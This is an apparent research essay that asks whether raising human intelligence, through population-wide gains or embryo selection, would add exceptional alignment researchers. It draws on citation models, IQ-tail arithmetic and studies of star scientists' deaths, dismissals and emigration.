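In 2016 the network scientist Roberta Sinatra and her colleagues tried to build a model that separates luck from what a scientist brings to every project. *Success and luck in creative careers* (Janosov, Battiston and Sinatra, 2019) gives the model as *S* = *Q* × *p*. *S* is the impact of one piece of work, usually measured by its citations. *Q* is what the scientist brings, and it stays the same throughout a career. *p* is the luck of the project, drawn anew each time from a distribution that is the same for everyone in the field.

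*Author Impact* (2020), a review of ways to measure scientists' influence, gives the formula for estimating *Q*:

*Q* = e^(average of log *c* − *μ*)

In this formula, *c* is the number of citations to each of the scientist's papers, and *μ* is the average logarithm of luck in the field. Suppose a scientist has three papers with 5, 20 and 80 citations. Averaging the logarithms of these numbers and converting back gives 20. If the typical luck factor in the field is 4, the scientist's *Q* is 20 ÷ 4 = 5.

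A second scientist with papers cited 2, 2 and 2,000 times has the same *Q*, because 2 × 2 × 2,000 equals 5 × 20 × 80. The second scientist has nearly 20 times as many citations in total, but in the model that difference is due to luck. To get a high *Q*, a person has to do well consistently.

The main evidence for the model is the random-impact rule, which says that a person's most successful work is equally likely to be any of the works in their career. If fame steadily raised the impact of each new paper, the best one would tend to come late. Janosov and colleagues found the same pattern in other creative careers, including music and literature, where the model also reproduced the differences between people. So something stable about individuals does seem to affect their success.

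*Q* isn't necessarily talent, however. A scientist who spends a whole career at a famous university or in a popular field could also have a high *Q* throughout. Simkin (2021), in *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact*, showed that ability may not be needed to explain Sinatra's findings. In his older model, scientists cite a few papers at random and copy some of the references in them. That model contradicted her findings, but simulations of an improved version gave similar results to hers.

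An earlier critique, *Success in creative careers depends little on product quality* (Simkin, 2020), reported a correlation of only 0.19 between *Q* and winning a Nobel Prize in Sinatra's data. This is weaker evidence against the model than it seems, because correlations with rare outcomes are low, as they were for inventing in Finland. If the prize had gone to exactly the top 1% of scientists on a score that follows a bell curve, the correlation between score and winning would be only about 0.27.

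If the model is right and higher ability raises *Q*, enhancement would improve all of a researcher's work by the same proportion. Luck would still matter, so even an enhanced researcher would need several attempts to produce something outstanding.

### Whether papers and citations measure breakthroughs

Shockley counted papers and Sinatra counted citations, but neither count directly measures the solutions that alignment needs. A paper count gives a minor result the same weight as a major one. Citations are better, but they also depend on how many people work on a topic. *Massive covidization of research citations and the citation elite* (Ioannidis, Bendavid and colleagues, 2022) found that 20% of citations to papers published in 2020 and 2021 went to work related to COVID-19. Akbaritabar and his co-authors told the science magazine Cosmos that nobody should treat either count as an objective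 measure of quality.

Both measures are especially poor for alignment research. The field is young, and its researchers have published many of their arguments on forums such as LessWrong instead of in journals. A flawed method that is popular with AI companies could also attract more citations than a correct theory that few people understand. The data on output are therefore good evidence that a few researchers have far more influence than others, but much weaker evidence about who makes correct discoveries.

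### Progress by sum and progress by best result

The value of an exceptional researcher also depends on how individual results combine into progress. In some work, such as collecting data or testing many systems for faults, every result contributes a little, and progress is roughly the sum of all results. In other work, such as searching for a proof, a field needs one result that is good enough, and many weaker ones can't replace it.

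When progress is the sum of individual researchers' output, an exceptional researcher is worth several ordinary ones. Shockley therefore advised laboratory managers to hire the best researchers, who earned perhaps 50% to 100% more than average but could produce ten times as much.

When only the best result counts, an exceptional researcher can be worth far more. Suppose that in Sinatra's model the logarithm of luck follows a bell curve with an SD of 1, and that an ordinary researcher has a *Q* of 1 and an exceptional one has a *Q* of 7.4 (e²). The exceptional researcher's work is then 7.4 times as good on average, so this person is worth about seven ordinary researchers under progress by sum. The next table shows each researcher's chance of producing a result above a given quality, where 1 is the quality of an ordinary researcher's typical project.

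| Quality needed | Chance per project, ordinary researcher | Chance per project, exceptional researcher | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.4 | 1 in 44 | 1 in 2 | 22 |
| 55 | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 44 | 720 |
| 400 | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 32,000 | 32,000 |

In the middle row, if 1,000 ordinary researchers each complete ten projects, there is a 27% chance that at least one of them solves the problem. One exceptional researcher who completes ten projects has a 21% chance. For the hardest problem, adding ordinary researchers barely helps, and even the exceptional one will probably fail.

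These ratios depend on how luck is distributed. If very lucky projects were more common than a lognormal curve predicts, ordinary researchers would occasionally solve very hard problems. For example, if the chance of a project's luck exceeding some high level were inversely proportional to the square of that level, the exceptional researcher would be about 55 times as likely to succeed as an ordinary one, however hard the problem was. The two curves are difficult to tell apart using citation data because they differ most at the extreme end, where there are very few cases.

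Citations suggest that the best results matter much more than the rest, even among outstanding scientists. *Sandpile Universality in Social Inequality* analysed the papers of 20 Nobel laureates and other prize winners and found that about 15% of each person's papers received about 85% of that person's citations. However, major results often depend on data, instruments and failed attempts that few people cite, so ordinary work as a whole probably matters more than these figures imply.

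Alignment probably includes both kinds of work. If someone found a training method that reliably gave AI systems the intended goals, other developers could copy it, and one exceptional researcher might be worth hundreds of others. But people would still have to check each new system for unwanted goals, and in that work an exceptional researcher would be worth only as many ordinary ones as it would take to do the same amount of checking.

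## How raising average intelligence changes the number of exceptional people

If alignment depends on a few results that only exceptional people can produce, the number of such people matters more than the average. A small rise in the average increases that number by a much larger proportion, because exceptional people are in the thin upper tail of the bell curve.

### Moving the whole curve

About 0.135% of people have an IQ above 145, which is three standard deviations above the mean. If everyone gained 15 points, everyone who had been above 130 would now be above 145. The share above 145 would therefore rise to 2.28%, about a 17-fold increase. The share above 160 would rise from 0.003% to 0.135%, about a 43-fold increase.

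| IQ threshold | Share above it now | Increase if everyone gains 5 points | Increase if everyone gains 15 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 1 in 44 | 2.1-fold | 7-fold |
| 145 | 1 in 740 | 2.8-fold | 17-fold |
| 160 | 1 in 32,000 | 3.9-fold | 43-fold |
| 175 | 1 in 3.5 million | 5.3-fold | 110-fold |
| 190 | 1 in 1 billion | 7.4-fold | 290-fold |

The factor grows with the threshold because the number of people falls by a larger proportion with each step up in IQ. For each person above 145, there are about 16 between 130 and 145, and a 15-point gain lifts all of them above 145. For each person above 160, there are about 42 between 145 and 160.

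The general rule is short. If the gain is *d* SDs and the threshold is *t* SDs above the old mean, the number of people exactly at the threshold changes by a factor of:

e^(*dt* − *d*²/2)

If the average rises by one SD, each additional SD in the threshold multiplies this factor by e, or about 2.7. If the average rises by 5 points, each additional SD multiplies it by only 1.4. The numbers in the table, which count everyone above the threshold, grow at nearly the same rate.

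A programme that reaches few children has a much smaller effect. Out of a million births, about 32 children would normally have an IQ above 160. If 10,000 of the million (1%) gain 15 points, 13 or 14 of those 10,000 will be above 160, when normally there would probably be none. The total above 160 rises to about 45, an increase of 42%, while the number above 145 rises by only 16%.

With a larger gain, fewer children are needed to produce the same number of exceptional people. If 10,000 children gained 50 points and so averaged 150, about 2,500 of them would be above 160. Producing as many with a 15-point gain would take 1.9 million children. On the normal curve, about 4,100 of the 130 million children born worldwide each year are above 160, so the 10,000 enhanced children would add about 60% to one year's total.

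### What choosing embryos would add

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) often produces several embryos, and a clinic could implant the one whose genes predict the highest intelligence. *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014) estimates how much this could raise IQ, assuming that the genetic potential of one couple's embryos varies with an SD of 7.5 IQ points. According to a blog post about the paper, *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), Shulman and Bostrom simulated 10 million couples and found that choosing the best of ten embryos gave an average gain of 11.5 points. A direct calculation gives the same result, since the highest of ten random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 SDs above the mean, and 1.54 × 7.5 is about 11.5.

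Later calculations gave smaller gains. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, by the independent researcher Gwern Branwen, starts from evidence that common genetic variants explain at least 33% of the variation in intelligence scores. Only about half of that variation occurs between siblings, so the standard deviation among embryos is 15 × √(0.33 ÷ 2), or about 6 IQ points. Branwen put the upper limit on the gain from selecting the best of ten embryos at 9 points.

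Real predictors do worse than this limit. The one Benson-Tilsen cites explains a little over 12% of the variation, which gives a gain of 5 to 6 points by the same formula. The gain would be smaller if the predictor was less accurate for comparing siblings than for comparing strangers. The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* calculates gains from how much siblings differ and how accurate prediction is within families, and concludes that selection for traits of this kind has limited use.

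If every couple in a generation chose the best of ten embryos, even Shulman and Bostrom's 11.5-point gain would produce fewer exceptional people than a simple shift of the IQ curve suggests. Moving the whole curve up by 11.5 points would multiply the number of people above 145 by nearly 10 and the number above 160 by nearly 20. But most people above 160 already owe part of their score to a lucky mix of their parents' genes, and choosing the best embryo can't add the full gain to a mix that was already good. Selection therefore narrows the spread of scores as it raises the mean, so the number of people above 145 would grow between five- and six-fold, and the number above 160 about seven-fold.

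Shulman and Bostrom concluded that embryo selection alone would probably have significant but not drastic effects over 50 years, and that large effects could build up over several generations. They thought making eggs and sperm from stem cells could speed this up. Laboratories could select embryos, turn their cells into eggs and sperm within about six months, combine these into new embryos and select again, without waiting for anyone to grow up. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, as summarised in *SRG 4*, raises the possibility of a population whose average member is smarter than anyone who has ever lived.

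### Where the calculation can fail

The calculation assumes that intelligence follows a normal curve far into the tail. *The power of selection* (Benson-Tilsen, writing as tsvibt, 2022) gives the usual justification, that the sum of many small random influences is roughly normal. This approximation is much better in the middle of the curve than at its ends. For example, the number of heads in 100 coin tosses has a mean of 50 and an SD of 5. The normal curve gives a 1 in 740 chance of 65 or more heads, and the true chance is 1 in 570. For 85 or more heads, seven SDs above the mean, the normal curve gives 1 in 780 billion, but the true chance is about 1 in 4 trillion. The approximation should be better for intelligence, which depends on thousands of genetic variants, than for 100 coin tosses, but nobody can check it in the far tail.

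Real gains may also be uneven. Average IQ scores rose by about 3 points per decade for much of the twentieth century, as *SRG 4* notes. If that rise had moved the whole curve, 30 years of it would have produced about ten times as many people above 160. But in 1989 the psychologists Thomas Teasdale and David Owen reported that, in a large sample, the rise had mainly reduced the number of low scores, with no increase in very high ones. We would expect this pattern if the causes were better nutrition and less lead, which help the worst-off children most. Genetic changes might spread the gains more evenly, but these results show that the average can rise without an increase in very high scores.

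IQ tests measure very high intelligence poorly. A reference sample of 2,000 people contains two or three people above 145 and probably none above 160. Scores above about 145 therefore depend on extrapolation and on a handful of the hardest questions, where one careless mistake can lower a score by several points. If enhancement multiplied the number of people above 160, the increase would be hard to verify until researchers could examine those people's careers.

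A gain in IQ might also fail to bring the abilities that usually accompany a high score. People who practise IQ tests raise their scores without becoming better at much else. Enhancement should improve ability more broadly than practice does, but it could still raise test scores more than, say, philosophical judgement. If a 15-point gain in IQ raised the ability that alignment needs by only half an SD, the number of people more than three SDs above the current mean in that ability would rise 4.6-fold instead of 17-fold. The number above four SDs would rise about 7-fold instead of 43-fold.

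The effect of traits that enhancement leaves unchanged depends on how they combine with intelligence. If alignment needs people who are above IQ 145 and also in the top 2.28% for persistence, and the two traits are unrelated, about 1 person in 33,000 qualifies today. After a 15-point gain for everyone, 1 in 1,900 would, which is still a 17-fold increase, though from a much smaller starting number. If strength in one trait can make up for weakness in another, the increase is smaller. In the example with Shockley's eight factors, raising everyone by one SD on a single factor would only triple the number of people who match the output of today's top 1 in 740.

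### Seven standard deviations

None of these shifts would produce many people as intelligent as Benson-Tilsen wants. If everyone on Earth gained 15 points, about eight people would have an IQ above 205, which is seven SDs above the present mean. In a group that averaged 150, about 1 in 8,000 people would. To get many such people, biologists would have to raise a whole group's average most of the way to 205.

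Benson-Tilsen set the target that high because he thinks alignment needs abilities that nobody alive has. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, he notes that six SDs corresponds to about one person in a billion, so a few such people should already be alive, while seven corresponds to about one in a trillion. He aims no higher because each further change to the process that creates people adds risk.

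By his own arithmetic, genetic selection falls well short of the seven-SD target. If a predictor explains a ninth of the variation in IQ, 10 SDs of selection on that predictor would raise IQ by 10 × √(1/9), or 3.3 SDs, which is 50 points. To reach seven SDs from average parents with the same selection, the predictor would have to explain about half of the variation.

Even with such a predictor, nobody knows whether the effects of the variants that raise IQ would keep adding up in a person at seven SDs, who would carry far more of them than anyone ever has. Geneticists find these variants by comparing ordinary people, in whom each one adds a fraction of a point. The effects may well keep adding up, since animal breeders have pushed traits such as milk yield far beyond the range of the original herds. But the breeders worked over many generations and could discard the animals that did badly.

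There is also no evidence about what such a person could do. One reader of *SRG 4* pointed out that a wasp could far surpass every other wasp and still be unable to build a simple computer. Another argued that a person three SDs above von Neumann could perhaps master any given field better than anyone else but would not have time to master them all. Benson-Tilsen calls IQ a "very imperfect" proxy but good enough for finding useful genes, though no data exist to check how well the proxy holds at seven SDs.

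### From very able people to alignment researchers

The increase in the supply of researchers would depend heavily on how able a researcher needs to be. Gibson (1970) tested a sample of working scientists and found IQs from 110 to 141, with a mean of 126.5. Fifteen per cent scored below 118, usually considered the pass mark for the 11-plus, the British entrance exam for selective secondary schools. If everyone gained 15 points, the number of people above the scientists' average would rise less than six-fold.

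Eminent scientists seem to score higher. Around 1950 the psychologist Anne Roe gave specially written tests to 64 of the most distinguished American scientists, and their median verbal score converts to an IQ of about 166. The same gain would increase the number of people above 166 about 60-fold. Converting the scores to IQ relies on the same extrapolation that makes high scores uncertain, so the 60-fold estimate is much less secure than the sixfold one.

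Most people with very high scores don't become academic researchers. In the Duke sample, whose members had scored in the top 0.01% as children, only 7.5% were tenured professors by age 40. A million births normally include 100 such people, so seven or eight would become tenured professors. If everyone gained 15 points, about 3,300 would reach that level and, at the same rate, about 245 would become professors. Universities would not create that many posts just because more people were qualified, and many of these people would have to do research elsewhere or find other work.

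Very few of today's ablest people work on alignment. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 people worldwide do, and that 300 of them have an IQ above 145. Of the 11 million or so people whom the normal curve puts above that level, about 1 in 37,000 therefore works on alignment. If career choices stayed the same, each form of enhancement would add the following number of alignment researchers above 145:

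| Who gains | Additional people above 145 | Additional alignment researchers above 145 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone alive gains 15 points | 173 million | about 4,700 |
| 1% of one year's births worldwide gain 15 points | 28,000 | fewer than 1 |
| 10,000 children gain 50 points | 6,300 | about 1 for every 6 such groups |

Replacing the 1,000 with 5,000 would multiply the last column by five, but the two smaller programmes would still have almost no effect. The estimate for the third row may be too low, because people with higher ability are more likely to do research, and thousands of these children would have IQs above 160. Even so, the result depends far more on what enhanced people choose to do than on their number. If 1% of the 10,000 children in the third row went into alignment, the field would gain 100 researchers.

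## What happened when leading scientists died, were dismissed or emigrated

If a hundred exceptional people joined alignment research, they would produce their own results, but they would also affect other researchers. They might give colleagues ideas, train students and attract more people to the field, but they might also take jobs that others would have had or discourage rival approaches. The field could therefore gain much more or much less than what they produced themselves. Economists have measured these side effects by studying events that suddenly removed leading scientists from a field or brought them into one.

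### Why sudden events are informative

Scientists who work with stars tend to publish more than those who don't, but that is weak evidence that the stars help them. Productive scientists seek each other out, so a star's collaborators would probably have done well anyway. A new laboratory can also raise the output of everyone in a department, including the star.

A sudden death changes a scientist's circle of collaborators for reasons unrelated to that scientist's own ability or plans. To estimate its effect, economists usually compare two changes:

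1. They count the papers that the dead star's co-authors published each year before and after the death.
2. They do the same for similar scientists whose star co-author stayed alive.
3. They attribute to the death only the gap between the two changes.

Suppose the bereaved co-authors fall from 10 papers a year to 9, while the comparison scientists, who are also aging, fall from 10 to 9.8. Without the death, the bereaved co-authors would presumably have published 9.8, so the death reduced their output by 0.8 papers a year, or about 8%. The method assumes that both groups' output would otherwise have followed the same path. Economists can check whether the paths matched before the death, but not whether they would have kept matching.

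### Co-authors of scientists who died

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008), in *Superstar Extinction*, applied this method to medical research. They listed 10,349 elite American life scientists, about 5% of the profession, using grants, citations, patents, prizes and membership of the National Academy of Sciences. Between 1979 and 2003, 112 of these scientists died suddenly, aged 67 or younger and still doing research. They left out another 136 whose colleagues could have seen the death coming. They then found 5,267 co-authors of the 112 on the staff of American medical schools, and matched nearly all of them with co-authors of living stars who had similar ages, publication records and histories of collaboration.

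The economists counted each co-author's papers, giving more weight to those in journals whose articles attract more citations. After the star's death, this measure fell by 8.2% relative to the comparison group. The fall was 5.3% for papers written without the star. The decline became clear only after three or four years, and output never recovered. Grief would probably have reduced output immediately and then faded. When the economists assigned made-up death dates to the comparison group, they found no effect.

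Co-authors lost more output when their subject was closer to the star's. Those in the top quarter for shared research keywords lost about 17%, compared with 6% or 7% for the rest. The loss was about 11% when the star was among the most cited and 3% when not, although that difference falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Co-authors at the star's own institution did no worse than those elsewhere. The loss was not significantly larger when the star had large grants, or had ties to the panels that award grants at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. Azoulay and colleagues concluded that co-authors had mainly lost a source of ideas rather than a patron, but they could not rule out that some stars had used their influence with journal editors.

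The average star had 47 co-authors. If each lost 5.3% of their independent output, the total loss was about what two and a half average co-authors produce independently, in addition to the loss of the star's own work. In a small field, 47 co-authors could be a large share of the researchers, so one outstanding newcomer might affect most of the field, but only if they worked on the same problems as the others.

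Losing an ordinary collaborator can also reduce an inventor's earnings and output. Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018), in *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, used tax and patent records for all American patent inventors from 1996 to 2012. In a 2015 draft, Jaravel and colleagues counted 4,714 premature deaths, including only inventors who died by the age of 60 and had at least one co-inventor. The surviving co-inventors earned 4% less after eight years than the co-inventors of similar people who had not died, and they had 15% fewer patents, weighted by citations.

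Jaravel and colleagues attributed the effect to close-knit teams, whose members had become more valuable to each other the longer they worked together. They ruled out disruption to the inventor's company, and the loss of contacts or of a more senior person's guidance, as the main causes. By contrast, most of the life scientists had written only one or two papers with the star, the last of which appeared an average of nine years before the star died. Both kinds of loss are probably real. But enhanced newcomers to alignment would have no long partnerships at first, and if they pushed established researchers out, they would break up some existing ones.

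### Outsiders who entered the field

The physicist Max Planck remarked that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested this by following the fields of star scientists who died, rather than their co-authors. It covered 452 deaths, many of them after long illnesses. A program that groups papers by similar words and keywords identified 3,076 narrow subfields in which these scientists had worked. The comparison group was 31,142 subfields of living stars, matched on the star's age and on the journal, date, number of authors and citations of one of the star's papers.

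Papers by the star's former co-authors in these subfields fell by 20.7%, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Because the co-authors had written only about 11% of the papers beforehand, total output rose by about 5%, a change too small and uncertain to distinguish from none. This total excludes the star's own papers, so it does not show that the subfield as a whole became more productive.

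The 20.7% fall may be larger than the 8.2% fall in *Superstar Extinction* because some co-authors switched topics. *Superstar Extinction* counted everything a co-author published, while the later study counted only papers in the star's subfields.

The extra papers by people who had never worked with the star were disproportionately important ones:

| Citation rank among all papers of the same year | Change in number of papers by non-collaborators |
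|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | −3% |
| Second quarter | +1% |
| Third quarter | +3% |
| 75th to 95th percentile | +13% |
| 95th to 99th percentile | +26% |
| Top 1% | +38% |

The changes in the first three rows are statistically indistinguishable from zero. Most of the new papers' authors had done little or no work in the subfield before. They tackled its central questions but drew on more recent research and mostly cited work from outside the subfield. They did not overturn what the star had established.

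The stars did not seem to be deliberately controlling who entered their fields, since only three of the 452 had sat on an NIH grant panel in the five years before their death, and only three had edited journals. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to compete with a famous expert. Outsiders' papers increased by 13% after the death of a star with above-average citations, but by only 4%, which could be due to chance, after the death of a less cited one. The increase came mainly in the fields of stars who died relatively young, so elderly scientists who refused to retire can't explain it.

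A star's former collaborators may also have kept outsiders away. Among the most eminent stars, outsiders' papers rose by about 14% in subfields where few of the star's collaborators had sat on grant panels, but did not rise where more of them had. The second group contained relatively few subfields, and Azoulay and colleagues warn that these comparisons show only correlations.

Whether gatekeeping does harm is also unclear. An early draft by Azoulay and colleagues concluded that stars tend to keep control of their fields "a bit too long". The published paper is more cautious. The outsiders' total output did not rise, because they had moved from other topics, and the effect on those topics is unknown. The economists also suggest gatekeeping may be useful in a new field, because shared assumptions let people build on each other's work.

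Alignment is a new field, so enhanced researchers could either help or hinder it. Alignment researchers disagree about what would count as a solution, and someone of outstanding ability might persuade them to agree on methods and standards. That person might also be wrong, and others might then hesitate to pursue a better idea. In medicine, a mistaken approach eventually fails in patients or experiments, which limits how long a star can mislead the field. Researchers trying to predict the behaviour of AI systems that don't exist yet have fewer chances to discover such mistakes.

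### Colleagues of scientists whom the Nazis dismissed

On 7 April 1933 the new Nazi government passed a law that expelled Jews and people it considered "politically unreliable" from the civil service, which included most German professors. Universities dismissed about 15% of their researchers within two years. Albert Einstein and John von Neumann were among those who lost their posts.

Waldinger (2009), in *Peer Effects in Science*, collected data on every physicist, chemist and mathematician at Germany's 33 universities from 1925 to 1938. Dismissals removed 13.6% of the physicists, 13.1% of the chemists and 18.3% of the mathematicians. Onozuka (小野塚, 2012), in a Japanese review of the research, *大学学部内での研究者間ピア効果*, notes that some departments lost more than half their scholars while others in the same university lost none. Waldinger could therefore compare scientists who kept their jobs in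 badly hit departments with scientists in untouched ones. He measured their output by counting their papers in leading journals, both with and without weighting by citations.

*Peer effects in science* (Waldinger, 2012) reports that scientists whose departments had lost many good researchers published as much afterwards as those whose departments had lost none. Even very high-quality scientists had no effect on the output of others in their department. Waldinger got the same result when he compared only people in the same specialism, such as theoretical physics.

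Losing a co-author of average quality reduced a physicist's output by about 13% and a chemist's by about 16.5%, and losing a better one reduced it further. Only losing a co-author from the previous four years had an effect. Mathematicians wrote too few joint papers for Waldinger to measure the effect on them. His figures are higher than those for the American life scientists, probably because most of the life scientists' collaborations had lapsed years before. Emigration also ended almost all collaboration between the exiles and the scientists who stayed in Germany.

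So adding one enhanced researcher to an alignment institute might do little for colleagues who didn't work with them. But professors in 1930s Germany ran their own research and wrote to distant colleagues when they wanted advice. Alignment researchers in an AI company often share code, models and projects, so their colleagues may be more like Waldinger's co-authors.

### Students, and a comparison with bombed buildings

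Doctoral students suffered much more from the dismissals than established scientists did. According to the citation-data company Clarivate, Waldinger found that the students became less likely to publish and to get good jobs. In a 2010 paper on mathematics students, he estimated that when the quality of a department's professors was one standard deviation higher, a student was 13 percentage points more likely to publish a dissertation in a top journal and 10 points more likely to become a full professor.

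In another version of *Peer Effects in Science*, Waldinger attributes the difference to networks. Professors already have contacts at other universities, while students depend on their local department for teaching, problems to work on and introductions. In the American data, the damage from a star's death was similarly smaller for co-authors with longer careers, and it disappeared for those about 25 years into their careers.

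An enhanced researcher might therefore do more for alignment by supervising students than by advising experienced colleagues, especially if the field has few good supervisors. The benefit would come slowly, because students would need several years to become independent, and it would be limited by the number of students one person can supervise.

Waldinger's *Bombs, Brains, and Science* also compares the loss of scientists through the dismissals with the loss of buildings through the Allied bombing of German universities in the Second World War. The bombing destroyed much of some departments and spared others. Losing 10% of its scientists reduced a department's output by about 0.2 standard deviations in the short run, while losing 10% of its buildings reduced it by about 0.05. The effect of the bombing faded as universities rebuilt, but the damage from the dismissals persisted for decades.

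This is consistent with his finding that colleagues had no effect on each other. The dismissed scientists were often the best in their fields, so their departments lost the work they would have published. The departments also hired weaker people for years afterwards, which Waldinger thinks explains much of the lasting damage. In a field with few posts, a single good or bad appointment could matter for a long time. The comparison with buildings is harder to apply to alignment, since physics and chemistry in the 1930s needed far less equipment than AI research does now.

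### Chemists and mathematicians who arrived

Many of the dismissed scientists went to the United States. *Persecution and Escape* by Becker, Lindenthal and colleagues (2022) shows that dismissed academics were more likely to emigrate if they knew people who had left early, and that they tended to follow them to the same places. Those who reached America were therefore not a random sample of the dismissed. If chemists had gone to America because their subjects were already growing there, for example, patents in those subjects would have increased even without them.

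Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2014) worked around this problem in *German Jewish Emigrés and U.S. Invention*. They compared American patents in the émigré chemists' research fields with those in other German chemists' fields, and found that patenting by American inventors rose by 31% more in the émigrés' fields. They then repeated the analysis using the pre-1933 fields of all the dismissed chemists, whether or not they had reached America. Because the Nazis did not base dismissals on the prospects for American chemistry, this removes most of the effect of the émigrés' own choices. They again found a substantial increase.

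The increase came from people new to these fields. American inventors already working in them did not become more productive. This seems to conflict with the evidence on the deaths of star scientists, since outsiders entered medical subfields after a star died but chemical ones after a star arrived. The most likely explanation is that the émigrés brought knowledge that few Americans had, and so opened new areas of work. The life scientists who died had dominated their subfields for years. An enhanced researcher who started a new line of work in alignment might therefore attract people to it at first and deter them some years later.

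Chemists who entered a growing industry did not have to compete for a fixed number of patents, but American mathematicians worked in a field with less room to grow. After the Soviet Union collapsed, several hundred Soviet mathematicians moved to the United States. Soviet and American mathematicians had worked in relative isolation for decades and specialised in different subjects. In a 2012 paper, the economists George Borjas and Kirk Doran could therefore study the effects of the migration by comparing Americans whose subjects overlapped heavily with Soviet strengths to those whose subjects did not.

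American mathematicians in the overlapping subjects published less after the Soviet émigrés came. They became more likely to move to lower-ranked universities or stop publishing, and less likely to write outstanding papers. The émigrés' papers roughly made up for the loss, but Borjas and Doran found no evidence that the émigrés greatly increased the total output of American mathematics. Universities created few extra posts and journals added few extra pages, so the émigrés largely took jobs and journal space that Americans would have had.

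How much displacement matters depends on how much better the newcomers are than the researchers they replace. Suppose a field has 100 researchers who each produce one unit of work a year, and ten more people arrive. If employers create ten new posts, the field keeps everyone. If they don't, ten average researchers have to leave.

| Output of each newcomer | Field's gain with ten new posts | Field's gain if ten researchers have to leave |
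|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 10% | 0% |
| 1.5 units | 15% | 5% |
| 5 units | 50% | 40% |

Displacement cancels the whole gain when the newcomers are no more productive than the people they replace, but only a fifth of it when they are five times as productive. A shortage of alignment posts would therefore cancel a smaller share of a large enhancement gain than of a small one. The calculation ignores differences between approaches, so it might understate the loss if the ten people who left were the only ones pursuing a particular idea.

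### Losing one star and gaining many

The effect of losing a star is a poor guide to the effect of adding one, partly because a star's ideas remain in print after death. In *Superstar Extinction*, co-authors' output fell only after a delay, which is consistent with this, since they could go on using the star's last insights for a few years. The study therefore measured what co-authors lost when the star stopped producing new ideas, not what the star had contributed over a whole career. Azoulay and colleagues note that a full account would have to include what the field gained while the star was alive, and that they can't think of any experiment that would measure it.

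The bereaved co-authors had also written papers with about three other elite scientists on average, so a death typically took them from about four such partners to three. Gaining a first elite partner might help a researcher much more than gaining a fourth, and gaining a 41st much less. A death also ends partnerships that may have taken years to build, which a newcomer could not match at first. Data on losses could therefore understate the long-run benefit of adding enhanced researchers and overstate the benefit in the first few years.

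Nearly all of these deaths also happened one at a time. If hundreds of enhanced people entered alignment within a few years, they would compete with one another for posts, students and the best problems. Each might also be less likely to dominate the field, with rivals of similar ability. But if they had all grown up in the same programme and learned from the same teachers, they might share the same blind spots, and outsiders might find a group harder to challenge than one person.

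The stars in the American studies were roughly the top 5% of their profession, and other scientists could continue research on their subjects without them. Outsiders who moved into a star's field after the star died wrote some of its most cited papers. If alignment needs ideas that no one now alive could reach, no outsider could fill that gap, and none of these deaths, dismissals or migrations created a gap of that kind.

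## Long-run data on the knowledge a researcher must master

The chemists and mathematicians who emigrated to America were already trained, but enhanced children would first have to learn what alignment researchers already know. How long that takes affects whether they could help in time. The economist Benjamin Jones uses the term "burden of knowledge" for the growing amount that researchers must learn before they can add something new. A larger burden would delay enhanced researchers, but their higher ability might also help them learn faster.

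### How the burden of knowledge works

Isaac Newton wrote that he had seen further by standing on the shoulders of giants. Jones (2008), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’*, replied that a person has to climb the giants first, and that the climb gets longer as knowledge grows. His model has five steps:

1. Each area of invention, such as aircraft or drugs, rests on a body of basic knowledge. Jones pictures it as a circle with a depth *D*, which grows as technology advances.
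2. A future inventor learns a fraction *b* of the circle, at a cost of (*b* × *D*)^*ε*. The same fraction therefore costs more in a deeper field.
3. An inventor who knows more of the circle has more ideas, in proportion to *b*^*β*, because there are more facts and methods to combine.
4. People choose the *b* that gives them the highest lifetime income. Technology raises incomes, so longer training becomes worthwhile, but if *D* grows fast enough, *b* shrinks anyway and inventors specialise.
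5. An invention needs knowledge from the whole circle, so it takes a team of 1/*b* people, rounded up.

Suppose that *ε* is 1, that *D* doubles, and that people respond by spending 50% more on training. Each person's share of the circle falls to 1.5 ÷ 2, or 75%, of what it was. Someone who would once have learned half of the circle now learns three eighths, so covering the whole circle takes a team of three instead of two.

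The invention of the microprocessor is an example. Ted Hoff had the idea and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither knew how to turn the design into a working chip. Federico Faggin did, and he may have been the only person in the world who could.

### Patents, Nobel Prizes and age

Jones tested the model on 2.1 million American patents from 1975 to 1999. He found birth dates for about 56,000 of the inventors on a public website.

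| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Inventors per patent | from 1.73 to 2.33, a 35% rise |
| Age at first patent | up 0.66 years per decade |
| Chance that a lone inventor switches field between one patent and the next | down about 6% per decade |

Team size rose in all 36 of the technological categories Jones examined, switching between fields fell in 34, and age at first patent rose in 29. The age data are the weakest of the three, partly because inventors with a traceable birth date were not a random sample. Jones also counted only people whose first recorded patent came between the ages of 25 and 35, since older people might have patented before the records began. This limit probably makes the rise in age look smaller than it was.

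Jones also compared fields at the same date. To measure how much knowledge lay behind a patent, he counted the patents it cited, the patents those cited, and so on. Patents with more knowledge behind them had larger teams, and their inventors were less likely to switch fields. But inventors did not start later in fields with more knowledge behind them. The average age at first patent was about 29 in 31 of the 36 categories, from furniture to nuclear technology. Jones argues that people avoid fields with long training unless those fields are less crowded, so training times even out and inventors in fields with more knowledge specialise more instead. The age window may also have hidden some of the variation.

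The mean age at which Nobel laureates and great inventors produced their noted work also rose, by 6 years over the twentieth century, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Age and Great Invention* (2011). They became much less productive when young and did not make up for it after early middle age. Jones (2010) concluded in *Age and Great Invention* that their productive years had narrowed, and that the loss is especially large if raw ability peaks in youth.

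The trend was not steady in every field. Jones and Bruce Weinberg reported in 2011 that the share of Nobel-winning physics done by people under 30 peaked at 31% in 1923, during the quantum revolution. A new theory may make much old knowledge unnecessary, leaving newcomers less to learn. In *Age and scientific genius* (2014), Jones, Reedy and Weinberg also stress that some scientists make pioneering contributions much earlier or later than average.

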